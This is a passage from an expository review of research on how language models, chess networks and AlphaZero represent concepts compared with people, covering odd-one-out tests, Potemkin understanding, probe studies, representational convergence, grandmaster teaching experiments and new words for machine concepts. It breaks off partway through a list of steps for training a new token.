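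Much of the organisation did match. Using only the dimensions, a simple classifier assigned objects to the right one of 18 categories 83% of the time for ChatGPT-3.5, 78% for Gemini and 87% for people. Du and colleagues also report that 31 of ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated strongly with human ones, but they counted any correlation above 0.4 as strong. At 0.4, one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other, so the two could still differ on many objects, such as whether cages belong with animals.

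Both chatbots are now obsolete. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested newer open models that accept images on about 450,000 triplets. The table gives the share of triplets on which each size of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL model made the same choice as a person.

| Model size (parameters) | Immediate answer | After step-by-step reasoning | After training on human dimensions |
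|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8 billion | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| 30 billion | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

Guessing would score 33.3%. Because people disagree with one another, the highest expected score is about 68.7%. With reasoning, the models covered roughly 55–60% of the distance between guessing and that ceiling. Two other open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, did slightly better on a smaller set of triplets. The finding of partial agreement therefore still holds for these newer models, though all are much weaker than the best current systems.

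Du and colleagues had suggested that a model would choose more like people if its prompt emphasised the attributes that people care about. E and colleagues tried this on the smallest model by naming the dimension that had mattered most to the human choice. Agreement instead fell from 53.4% to 49.0%. Perhaps the model did not understand dimensions such as "metallic" quite as people do. But people's choices usually depend on more than one dimension, so an instruction to consider only one may have been unhelpful in itself.

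All these comparisons assume that a model has one stable organisation to compare. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) cast doubt on this for GPT-3. The similarities implied by the model's triplet choices accounted for 80% of the variance in those implied by people's choices. But when the study compared results from different tasks, including triplet choices, judgements of pairs and lists of features, it found that people's organisation was coherent across the tasks and GPT-3's was not.

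### Typical and untypical members

In the 1970s, psychologists asked people to rate how typical each item was of its category. An orange, for instance, is a very typical fruit, but a squash is not. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) combined data from three of these studies, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared the data with more than 40 language models.

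They first grouped the items by the similarity of their activations and measured how well the groups matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating some models a hundred times its size.

To measure typicality, Shani and colleagues compared how close a model's vectors for words such as "robin" and "penguin" were to its vector for "bird". They correlated the resulting rankings with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.2 for most models. They conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss much of their internal structure.

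The closeness of two vectors may be a poor measure of what a model treats as typical. Du and colleagues compared two ways of measuring similarity in Qwen2-VL, another image-reading model. Similarities based on its odd-one-out answers had a correlation of 0.70 with human ones, compared with 0.42 for those based on its vectors. For the text model Llama 3.1, the difference was small (0.51 against 0.49). At least some models may therefore give answers that are more human-like than their vectors.

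Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress information more efficiently than people do, at the cost of nuance. Their score combines the number of bits needed to specify an item's group with the spread of the items inside each group, and lower scores are better. The models' groups scored lower than the human categories. This is unsurprising, because the researchers formed the models' groups with k-means, which searches for groups with little spread, whereas human categories did not arise that way.

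*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) found a different mismatch in newer models. The researchers created 1,600 puzzles, 100 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. One "inside and outside" puzzle might require the solver to recolour whatever is inside a box, and another to delete it.

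The models' internal representations grouped the puzzles mainly by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving, and not by the 16 concepts. A person given the list of 16 concepts named the intended one 96.75% of the time. This comparison may exaggerate the difference between the models and people, because someone free to sort the puzzles in any way might also have put all the recolouring puzzles together.

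### Correct definitions and wrong applications

GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it correctly answered that the word did not rhyme. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) name such failures after Potemkin villages, which in legend were façades with nothing behind them.

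Their argument starts from why exams work for people. A student who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. Let F_h be the set of all the ways in which people interpret a concept, and f* the correct interpretation. A set of questions is a "keystone" if

every f in F_h that agrees with f* on those questions is f*.

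A model may interpret a concept in a way that no person would. It can then answer all the keystone questions correctly, which a person could do only by understanding the concept, and still make mistakes elsewhere that no person would make. So an exam designed for people is a valid test of a model only if any way the model might misunderstand the concept is also a way a person might.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met given conditions, and 40% of the time to edit an example correctly. They also wrongly judged whether something was an example 27.5% of the time, which is a failure score of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing.

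They also had models produce examples and non-examples of a concept, then classify them in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, but the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so in only 1.5% and 2%. DeepSeek-R1 still misclassified 23.5% of the examples in the main test, only slightly fewer than the average. It may have had a stable concept that differed from the human one, or some of the human labels may have been debatable, since they included judgements about which psychological biases appear in Reddit posts.

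The study's main weakness is that Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tasks to people. They assume that a person who can define a concept can also use it, and support this with examples of mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make. But many students can recite the definition of the sunk cost fallacy and still miss it in a real case. The results show that the models' definitions were a poor guide to their use of the concepts, but not how much worse the models were than people.

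The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates are probably out of date. Mondorf and colleagues' puzzles are a more recent test of consistent application, though they don't require definitions. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right, but every model solved all ten test grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Even so, a model with an independent 63% chance on each grid would solve all ten only about 1% of the time, so the best models must have found a rule they could apply reliably in some puzzles, though not in most.

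### Human concepts in a chess transformer

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues make the boldest claim of a difference between human and machine concepts in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They examined an 18-layer transformer with 270 million parameters. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. This one reads a chess position as text and plays at grandmaster level without a tree search.

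They trained probes for six concepts, such as centre control and knight outposts. An outpost is a square deep in the opponent's territory where a pawn protects the knight. The examples came from a suite of 1,500 positions that experts had labelled by theme. One type of probe was a vector v with few non-zero entries, chosen so that v·r was higher when the activations r came from a position with the concept than from one without it. The second was a standard linear classifier. Both used only the activations at the last token, from which the network predicts its move. The third was a small neural network that used the activations at all 79 tokens.

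Lomasov and colleagues tested layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. In the early layers, the best probes reached up to about 85% accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65% (guessing would give 50%). They conclude that the early layers represent chess as people do, while the deeper layers, which choose the move, develop "alien" representations.

They also tested whether the network had general concepts or had memorised familiar patterns. In Chess960, the pieces on the back rank start in a random order, which makes memorised openings useless, but concepts such as the knight outpost still apply. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. The table shows how well the sparse vectors, trained on ordinary chess, did on ordinary and Chess960 positions.

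| Concept | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10–20% and attribute it to memorisation, but their figures show smaller drops, from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across the three probes and about 8 on average. A probe can also lose accuracy on new positions because the probe itself has learned something specific to ordinary chess, regardless of what the network has learned. The network plays Chess960 at closer to amateur level, which is better evidence of memorisation.

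The fall in accuracy between layers could also have other explanations. Lomasov and colleagues report no probes on the raw board or on an untrained network, the baselines that McGrath and colleagues used for AlphaZero. Much of what makes an outpost is visible on the board, so high accuracy in early layers, which are close to the input, may show only that the network still retains the position.

The small neural network's results suggest a problem with the probes themselves. The network could in principle have matched the linear classifier by ignoring every token but the last, yet it was less accurate on all six concepts, by 12 to 17 percentage points on ordinary chess. Its low scores must therefore reflect how hard it was to train, perhaps because there were so few positions. McGrath and colleagues used at least 50,000 positions for each probe.

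The deeper layers might also store the concept at other tokens, discard it after use, or encode it non-linearly. One of the last two may have happened with AlphaZero's threats. None of these possibilities would make the network's concepts alien. To show that they are, someone would have to identify what the deeper layers represent instead and show that it affects the choice of move. The study does neither, so the fall in accuracy is better evidence that the probes are limited than that the concepts are alien.

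### Will the differences shrink?

Many researchers expect models to become more alike as they improve. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that larger networks represent things in increasingly similar ways, even when some learn from text and others from pictures, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

Hewitt and colleagues reject a similar argument, which they call "automatic convergence", that scale will eventually close the gap between human and machine concepts. The argument extrapolates from how quickly the overlap has grown, as models went from barely producing a coherent paragraph to writing poetry and code within a few years. They object that models still react to things that mean nothing to people, such as a single irrelevant word that drastically changes a response. They also expect the gap to widen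 as machines become superhuman, because people do not yet know how to do what those machines can do.

The evidence for the Platonic hypothesis has become more complicated. One way to compare a picture model with a language model is to take captioned photographs and find each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in the picture model and its caption's ten nearest in the language model. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. With 1,001 photographs, unrelated models would score about 1%. Other measures compare the whole arrangement of points.

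Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that size alone can inflate such scores. Many measures that compare whole arrangements give higher scores to layers with more activations, even if the layers are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so larger networks have more chances of a high score. They corrected for both effects by shuffling the items, so that captions no longer matched photographs, and measuring how far the real score exceeded the scores for shuffled items.

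After the correction, the convergence of whole arrangements largely disappeared, but agreement in neighbours remained. Two models might both place "robin" nearest to "sparrow" and "wren", but at different distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction for choosing the best pair of layers can itself remove the convergence, so they consider the question open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast harder to interpret.

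This dispute is mostly about whether models resemble one another, and models trained on similar data could converge on concepts that people do not share. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues that the evidence is compatible with models developing similar useful structures without converging on reality.

Model size seems to have little effect on how closely models agree with people. E and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues in which the scale of vision networks had essentially no effect on their agreement with human judgements, while the training data and objective mattered much more. BERT-large matched human categories as well as far larger models did. The largest Qwen3-VL agreed with people two or three percentage points more often than the smaller ones when it reasoned first, but less often when it answered immediately. Training on human dimensions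 helped all three sizes, so developers can narrow the gap if they work on it, but there is little sign that it closes otherwise.

The case for a widening gap between human and model concepts is also incomplete. When irrelevant words change a model's answer, that shows a difference between its concept and the human one, but future models may not have the same weakness. Superhuman skill also doesn't require new concepts. A calculator multiplies faster than any mathematician but has no concept that mathematicians lack, and a chess program could win by examining more positions with familiar concepts.

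Both sides could be right, because models can come to share more concepts with people while also gaining more that people lack. A chess network might come to represent king safety more as grandmasters do while also learning patterns no grandmaster has noticed. Odd-one-out tests could detect the first change but would probably miss the second, since they use everyday objects and score models by their agreement with people.

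## Concepts that only the machine has: AlphaZero and the grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's activations for chess patterns that no player has noticed. These concepts belong to M−H, Kim's label for what only machines represent. The researchers used AlphaZero's own choices instead of labelled examples to find them, then tried to teach some of them to four of the world's best players.

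"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" gives three possible reasons why a machine might outplay people: greater computing power, new ways of reasoning with knowledge that people already have, and knowledge that people lack. It sets computing power aside and calls both of the others "superhuman knowledge". A new combination of familiar chess ideas can therefore belong to M−H, the set of concepts that only the machine has. This makes it easier to find concepts in M−H than if each one had to be wholly new.

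### Turning a choice into a vector

Before each move, AlphaZero's tree search explores many possible lines of play and chooses the one it rates highest. Schut and colleagues assume that it chooses this line because some concept is more present in it than in the rejected lines. They then look for a direction in activation space that represents this concept.

Let z⁺ₜ stand for a layer's activations at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ for the activations at the same step of a rejected line. The concept vector v is the solution to this problem:

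minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + …

such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t.

The condition requires every position in the chosen line to score at least as high as its counterpart in the rejected line. As in a sparse probe, minimising the sum leaves most entries of v at zero. This fits the paper's definition of a concept as a minimal unit of knowledge.

Suppose that a layer has two activations and each line has two positions. The chosen line gives (3, 1), then (4, 2), and the rejected line gives (1, 1), then (2, 3). The vector (0.5, 0) scores the chosen positions 1.5 and 2 and the rejected ones 0.5 and 1. It ignores the second activation because that activation doesn't help separate the lines. The conditions as written also allow the vector (0, 0), which has an even smaller sum, so they need a margin. If each chosen position must score at least 1 higher than its counterpart, the solution is (0.5,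 0).

One pair of lines does little to determine a vector with 16,384 entries. Schut and colleagues therefore added rejected lines that branch off after one or more moves of the chosen line, and required the chosen line to score at least as high as each of them. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since AlphaZero might have picked between them arbitrarily. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

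The researchers also wanted concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training. They compared two versions of it that were 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger player would be expected to score about 61% of the points, and kept only positions where the two versions preferred different moves.

Schut and colleagues first checked their method by using it to find vectors for concepts that people already know. A 2023 preprint of the study includes a further check called concept amplification, which strengthens a concept in AlphaZero's activations to see how this affects its play. But they tried this only on strategic themes that people had labelled, not on the new concepts. The evidence that AlphaZero *uses* the new concepts is less direct. Their vectors fit the lines of play it chose, but a vector could do that without influencing the choice.

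### Teaching a weaker AlphaZero

A meaningless vector can satisfy the conditions by accident. If every comparison were a coin toss, the vector would pass ten comparisons in about one position out of a thousand, and a large collection of games contains many thousands of positions. Schut and colleagues expected many of their candidates to fit only one position or to represent familiar ideas, so they added two filters.

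One filter is whether a candidate concept can be taught. For each candidate, the researchers collected prototypes, other positions where the chosen line scores at least as high as a rejected line on the candidate's vector at every step. They split the prototypes randomly into a training set and a test set. The student had to understand chess but lack the concept, so they used an earlier version of AlphaZero's own network, saved during training. To check that the student lacked the concept, they measured how often its preferred move matched the final network's on the test prototypes. They chose the latest version that agreed on fewer than 20% of them.

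This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. That figure comes from the search for a student that didn't already know the concept, so it isn't the share of concepts that proved impossible to teach.

They then trained the student to copy the final network's move probabilities on the training prototypes. For each position, the error is

sum over moves of p · ln(p/q),

where p is the final network's probability for a move and q is the student's. If the final network gives two moves 80% and 20% and the student gives them 50% each, the error is about 0.19. It falls to 0 when the student matches exactly.

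For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, also labelled with AlphaZero's best play. This copy improved much less on the concept's test prototypes. Students trained for 50 passes through a small set of prototypes reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

This is good evidence that the vectors pick out something learnable, since the test positions were new to the student, but weaker evidence that each vector picks out one particular concept. Even when tested on random positions, students trained on prototypes improved more than students trained on random positions. The prototypes were apparently better training material overall, so part of the gain on each concept may have been a general improvement at chess.

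Donald Michie proposed teaching as a test of machine learning in 1988, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). He said that a "strong" machine learner should state what it has learned in explicit symbols, and that an "ultra-strong" one should also teach it to people, who can then show that they understood by using it. Schut and colleagues tried to teach people what AlphaZero had learned without first stating it.

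### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human ones

The other filter is novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of each set of activations. The rank is the number of independent directions needed to build every point in the set. For example, the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) have rank 1 because the second is twice the first. Adding the point (1, 0) raises the rank to 2.

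| Positions | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Highest possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

Representing AlphaZero's games took 412 more directions than representing human games at layer 19, the end of the network's main part, and 227 more at layer 23, which helps choose the move. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for new concepts in these two layers.

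They treat rank as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts, but rank can also rise because positions are more varied. They rejected this explanation because AlphaZero's games had a slightly lower rank at the input. That comparison may not be very informative, because both sets of games may have been close to the maximum possible rank. With 12 kinds of piece, 64 squares and no pawns on the first or last row, the placement of the pieces can vary in at most 736 independent ways.

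To score a single concept, they tried to rebuild its vector from k directions taken from human games, and again from k directions taken from AlphaZero's games:

novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero's directions.

They kept a concept only if its score was above zero for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Together, the two filters would leave about 175 of 10,000 candidates.

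The test is fairly lenient, because any difference above zero is enough to pass. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, so AlphaZero's directions might rebuild them better even if the concepts were familiar. Scoring familiar concepts found in the same way would show how large this advantage is.

A more basic limitation is that the filter compares concepts with human *games*, not with everything people know about chess. A player may know an idea well but seldom use it, perhaps because it is risky or because good opponents prevent it. Schut and colleagues chose a numerical measure because they thought human judgements of novelty would be too subjective. They point out that almost any new chess idea resembles an old one once someone describes it in words such as "sacrifice" or "weakness", but that it can still be new in how it applies to a certain type of position. This is a reasonable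 defence of the measure, but the filter still only supports the claim that a concept is unusual in human play, not that no human has it.

### Four grandmasters and thirteen concepts

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*. All have held world championship titles. Kramnik had co-written the earlier study of human concepts in AlphaZero. The published scores are anonymous.

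Each player worked on three or four concepts that none of the others saw, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In phase 1, they chose a move in each position. In phase 2, they studied the same positions along with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, but received no explanation in words. In phase 3, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told the players which puzzles shared a concept. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

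| Grandmaster | Solved in phase 1 | Solved in phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Scores went up for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and went down for two. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to phases 1 and 3 at random, so the later puzzles were not systematically easier, but with four per phase they could have been easier by chance. Grandmaster 1 accounts for five of the 11 additional solutions and grandmaster 4 for only one.

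The study reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and calls this statistically significant. The standard error looks too small. Eleven extra solutions over 13 concepts do give an average of 0.85. With eight concepts up, three unchanged and two down, the most even division possible is five gains of 2, three gains of 1 and two losses of 1. The standard deviation is then 1.14, so the standard error is

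1.14 / √13 ≈ 0.32,

and any other division consistent with the counts makes it larger. The main text does not explain how Schut and colleagues arrived at 0.12, and they may have calculated it over something other than concepts. With a standard error of 0.32, the average gain is 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of seven. Chance would still be an unlikely explanation if the 13 results were independent, but they come from only four people. Schut and colleagues themselves call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger one.

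### The bishop on g5

In one of the puzzles, White is about to make its ninth move. Chess notation names columns a to h from White's left and rows 1 to 8 from White's side. The obvious choice is to place a bishop on e3, near the centre, and the grandmaster who received this puzzle chose that move. AlphaZero's move, which the player had to find, takes the bishop two squares further, to g5, where it attacks a knight on f6.

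Black can drive the bishop away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. This is the position that the grandmaster's move would have produced, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

The difference matters several moves later. Black castles, which puts the king on g8, close to that pawn. The players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures a pawn there. This looks like a blunder, because Black's remaining knight moves from f6 to g4 and uncovers an attack on the queen by the bishop behind it. Instead of moving the queen to safety, White captures the knight with a pawn. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop on e3 captures that bishop.

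By the standard beginner values, White has given up a queen, worth nine points, for a pawn, a knight and a bishop, worth seven in total. In return, White's bishop on d4 has a clear diagonal to the squares beside Black's king. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better with Black's pawn on h6, which leaves the king exposed, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move to d2, and five moves later pushes the b-pawn and lets Black's queen capture it with check, although White's king is on the b-file. Opening lines towards one's own king is normally bad, but here it gives White space and an advantage. The grandmaster missed this idea too, but improved on this concept from 0 out of 4 in phase 1 to 2 out of 4 in phase 3.

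### Did they learn the concepts?

The players may have learned something more general than the 13 concepts. After studying a dozen solutions full of quiet moves and surprising sacrifices, a player might distrust the natural move and look for a less obvious one. Schut and colleagues concede that this priming could explain part of the improvement, but argue that top players already search for non-obvious ideas and so are probably less easily primed than weaker players.

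This reply is plausible, but the study had no control group that could test it. When the student was a network, Schut and colleagues compared teaching from prototypes with teaching from random positions. The equivalent for people would be to show some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, then give them the same phase 3 puzzles as the others. If those players improved just as much, the 13 concepts would not explain the improvement.

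Another way to test whether a player has grasped a particular concept is to ask them to predict whether it is present in new positions, as *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests doing with a person who has studied "superhuman chess concept 23". Grandmasters could sort a mixed set of puzzles into those that share a concept and those that do not. Someone who had only learned to look for strange moves would probably fail, because nearly all the puzzles have strange solutions.

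*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a different doubt, about what the grandmasters were missing. Strong players know that a bishop can provoke a weakening pawn move. They might reject the bishop move because they overlook the queen sacrifice four moves later, in which case they lack AlphaZero's ability to calculate, not one of its concepts. On this view, the puzzle reflects AlphaZero's computing power, which Schut and colleagues meant to set aside.

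The teachability filter partly answers this objection. It compares the moves two networks choose without a tree search, and the weaker network learned to choose the stronger one's moves in positions it had never seen. AlphaZero must therefore recognise something about these positions without searching through the possible replies, although a network may do a little calculation internally. But this only shows how AlphaZero can find the moves, and a grandmaster might find them in phase 3 by calculating for longer, having learned from phase 2 that it was worth the effort.

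Using AlphaZero's move as the correct answer is the right way to measure whether someone has learned to think like AlphaZero, but it is a less reliable measure of good chess, because some positions may have two equally strong moves and AlphaZero can be wrong. The positions were ones where two versions of the program disagreed, and those versions were only 75 Elo points apart, so the weaker version was presumably right in some of them.

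### A concept nobody can describe

Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the two puzzles as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. This description is broad enough that it would fit many good chess moves. They acknowledge that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts, and that it may not be clear what the two examples have in common.

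They tried to narrow down the new concept's meaning with a graph that links it to known ones. The concept was positively linked to "space", a measure of how much of the board a player controls, and to "recapture". Both fit the puzzles, but a player couldn't use either to decide when to move a bishop to g5. The grandmasters' comments were equally general. They called the ideas "clever", "something new" and "not natural", and found some of the positions hard to understand.

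A concept can exist before anyone has words for it, and people often learn from examples alone. But without a description, nobody can tell whether the grandmaster who improved from 0 to 2 learned AlphaZero's concept or a different one that recommends some of the same moves. A chess historian also can't check whether an earlier player already had AlphaZero's concept. This weakens both the claim that a person learned the concept and the claim that only machines have it. Freiesleben counts a concept as human only if someone can both use it and communicate about it, so even a grandmaster who solved every puzzle in phase 3 would have met only half of the requirement.

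The study also cannot show how much of M−H people could learn. Its filter kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn from a few examples, and these may also be easier for people. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defends the optimistic view that people could understand any concept a network has, given the right explanation and enough time and memory. The five concepts on which grandmasters did not improve are compatible with that view, since four solved puzzles might have been too few to learn from. Schut and colleagues suggest giving players unlimited time and letting them play their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it replies.

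### Explaining engine moves in words

Later chess research has mostly gone in other directions. Lomasov and colleagues adapted the sparse-vector method, but only to look for human concepts. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) addresses the problem of description by starting with words, without using activations.

The researchers asked language models to propose properties of a chess position, each written as a short computer program that answers true or false. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" was true of 61.5% of winning positions and 5.5% of losing ones. They kept a property if it was more common in winning positions by over one percentage point and did not overlap too much with a better one. To explain why an engine rates one move above another, their method picks useful properties that tend to hold after the better move but not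 after the weaker one. Some of the properties are unusual. One compares how many of each player's legal moves risk losing the piece that moves, which few people would think to count during a game.

Press and Golubev then tested the explanations on 24 new positions for each move. Eight followed the better move, eight followed the weaker one, and eight began with the better move but lost the advantage through a later mistake. A property's score is its accuracy on the group it gets wrong most often. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 0.03 when they simply asked it for explanations and 0.30 with their method, the best result among eight language models. That is still below the average of about 0.35 from tossing a coin for every position, although the comparison is a little unfair, because a rule about the board tends to give the same answer for similar positions and so gets whole groups wrong at once.

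Fifteen titled players also compared explanations produced with and without the method. They preferred the method's explanation in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.5% to 70.9%, so they may have had no real preference.

Anyone can read these properties and check them, which is impossible with Schut and colleagues' vectors. But Press and Golubev do not claim that the properties reproduce the engine's reasoning. A property could describe what good moves tend to lead to without being a concept the engine has. Press and Golubev also mention a 2026 study by Cui and colleagues, who turned engines' lines into written plans and tested whether people could still follow a plan when the opponent replied differently. This kind of test would suit AlphaZero's concepts, because a player who had only memorised a line would not know how to continue after an unexpected reply.

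People have also learned from game-playing machines without access to their activations. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues which found that human Go players improved after AlphaGo, partly by abandoning traditional strategies. In chess, Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan studied AlphaZero's games for their 2019 book *Game Changer* and noticed that it often advances its h-pawn to h6 to restrict a castled king. They could state this idea in a sentence, and other players could try it.

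## New words for machine concepts

Chess players have no convenient name for the AlphaZero concept that is supposed to link the bishop move to g5 with the quiet queen move to d2. Hewitt and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper that people will need new words, or neologisms, for such concepts. They also want new words for human concepts that models misunderstand, and they propose a way to teach the words to a language model.

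### From different concepts to new words

The argument starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. A modest version of this premise is well supported, for example by the picture classifier whose "animal" dimension included cages. Hewitt and colleagues argue that if the premise is true, understanding a model is a communication problem. People need to tell the model what they mean by "safe", and to find out what the model treats as a good answer. *Position: Interpretability is a Bidirectional Communication Problem* (2025) similarly argues that an explanation must be faithful to the model, understandable and well communicated, and that current research concentrates on faithfulness.

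Finally, communication needs words at a useful level of abstraction. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely be useful, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys almost nothing. Explanations of models can fail in the same two ways. A list of every calculation in AlphaZero's network is too detailed to follow, but "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is too vague to predict a move. Successful new words, such as "doomscroll", fall in between. They also combine with the rest of the language, so a person who has a word for a concept can ask for more of it, less of it or none.

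Hewitt and colleagues accept that naming a concept is not enough to understand it. They want neologisms for concepts that people can master with help but not alone, a range they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Some machine concepts may lie beyond that range. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls a concept "alien" if it matters to the model's computation but people could never understand it. The paper's optimistic view of what people can understand is only a conjecture. If it is false, people could name an alien concept, and perhaps even use the name to control a model, without understanding the concept.

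### Whether existing words are enough

Hewitt and colleagues concede that people may be able to describe any concept by combining existing words, but they expect many of these descriptions to be long and cumbersome. Someone without the word "house" would have to explain the idea every time, and could not coin "houseboat" or "courthouse".

This reply is sensible, but it supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. It shows that new words are convenient, not that we can't understand AI without them. The paper explains one of its own examples, the Dutch word *gezelligheid*, in a short phrase about warmth, cosiness and friendship. Convenience still matters a good deal. Chess players would struggle to discuss a game if they had to say "a move that attacks two pieces at once" instead of "fork".

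Recent evidence suggests that existing phrases can describe many of the concepts in language models. Some methods translate a model's activations into single tokens, so the concept of a black hole might appear only as "black". In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) use such tokens as clues. The model completes each clue into several candidate phrases, and the researchers compare the activations each phrase produces with the original ones. They tested this on 2,400 prompts that required the model to think of something the prompt did not name. On average across five models, the better version of their method ranked the right phrase among its top ten for 54.5% of prompts, compared with 21.7% for an earlier method. Replacing one phrase's representation with another's also shifted the models' answers as expected.

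In one example, a model gave the same answer to two puzzles about who was youngest, although the statements in one puzzle contradicted each other. The phrase "contradiction between the statements" appeared in the readout only for that puzzle. No single English word means this, but the phrase is clear. However, the main test used only concepts that the researchers could already name, and the method can only suggest phrases that the model can write. The method therefore can't show how many of a model's concepts don't fit any phrase.

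A model may also fail to act on a word that already exists. Language teachers call it "recasting" when they repeat a pupil's sentence correctly without pointing out the mistake. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) told Llama 3.1 to use recasting with beginners' English sentences. It recast only 17% of the sentences that contained mistakes, and explicitly corrected most of the others. Using a new word trained on eight definitions of recasting raised this to 62%. Putting all eight definitions in the prompt instead raised it to 94%, so ordinary language did convey the idea. But the model then also "corrected" 90% of the sentences that had no mistakes, compared with 54% for the new word.

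### Complete maps and lost detail

Some researchers hope to map all of a model's features and circuits, which might make new words unnecessary. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that this would work for large models, and note that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* without coming to understand it. The comparison is imperfect, because researchers know the exact strength of every connection in a neural network and can rerun the network as often as they like. But this difference arguably strengthens Hewitt and colleagues' point, since even complete knowledge of the calculations has not explained what large models do. A useful map would have to group the calculations into larger units, and people would then need names for those units.

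Another objection is that any abstraction loses information, so the ideal is an exact account of the mechanism. Hewitt and colleagues reply that nobody would explain a model's intelligence atom by atom. That answers someone who rejects all abstraction, but few researchers do. Researchers who trace circuits have already chosen a level of abstraction, and it may be better than everyday words for finding out why a model gets a certain kind of sum wrong. The reply therefore supports having words for some purposes, but it doesn't show that they are better for every purpose.

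### How to train a word

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before the first layer. Neologism learning adds one new embedding and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

1. The researcher adds a new token to the vocabulary and copies its starting embedding from an ordinary word.
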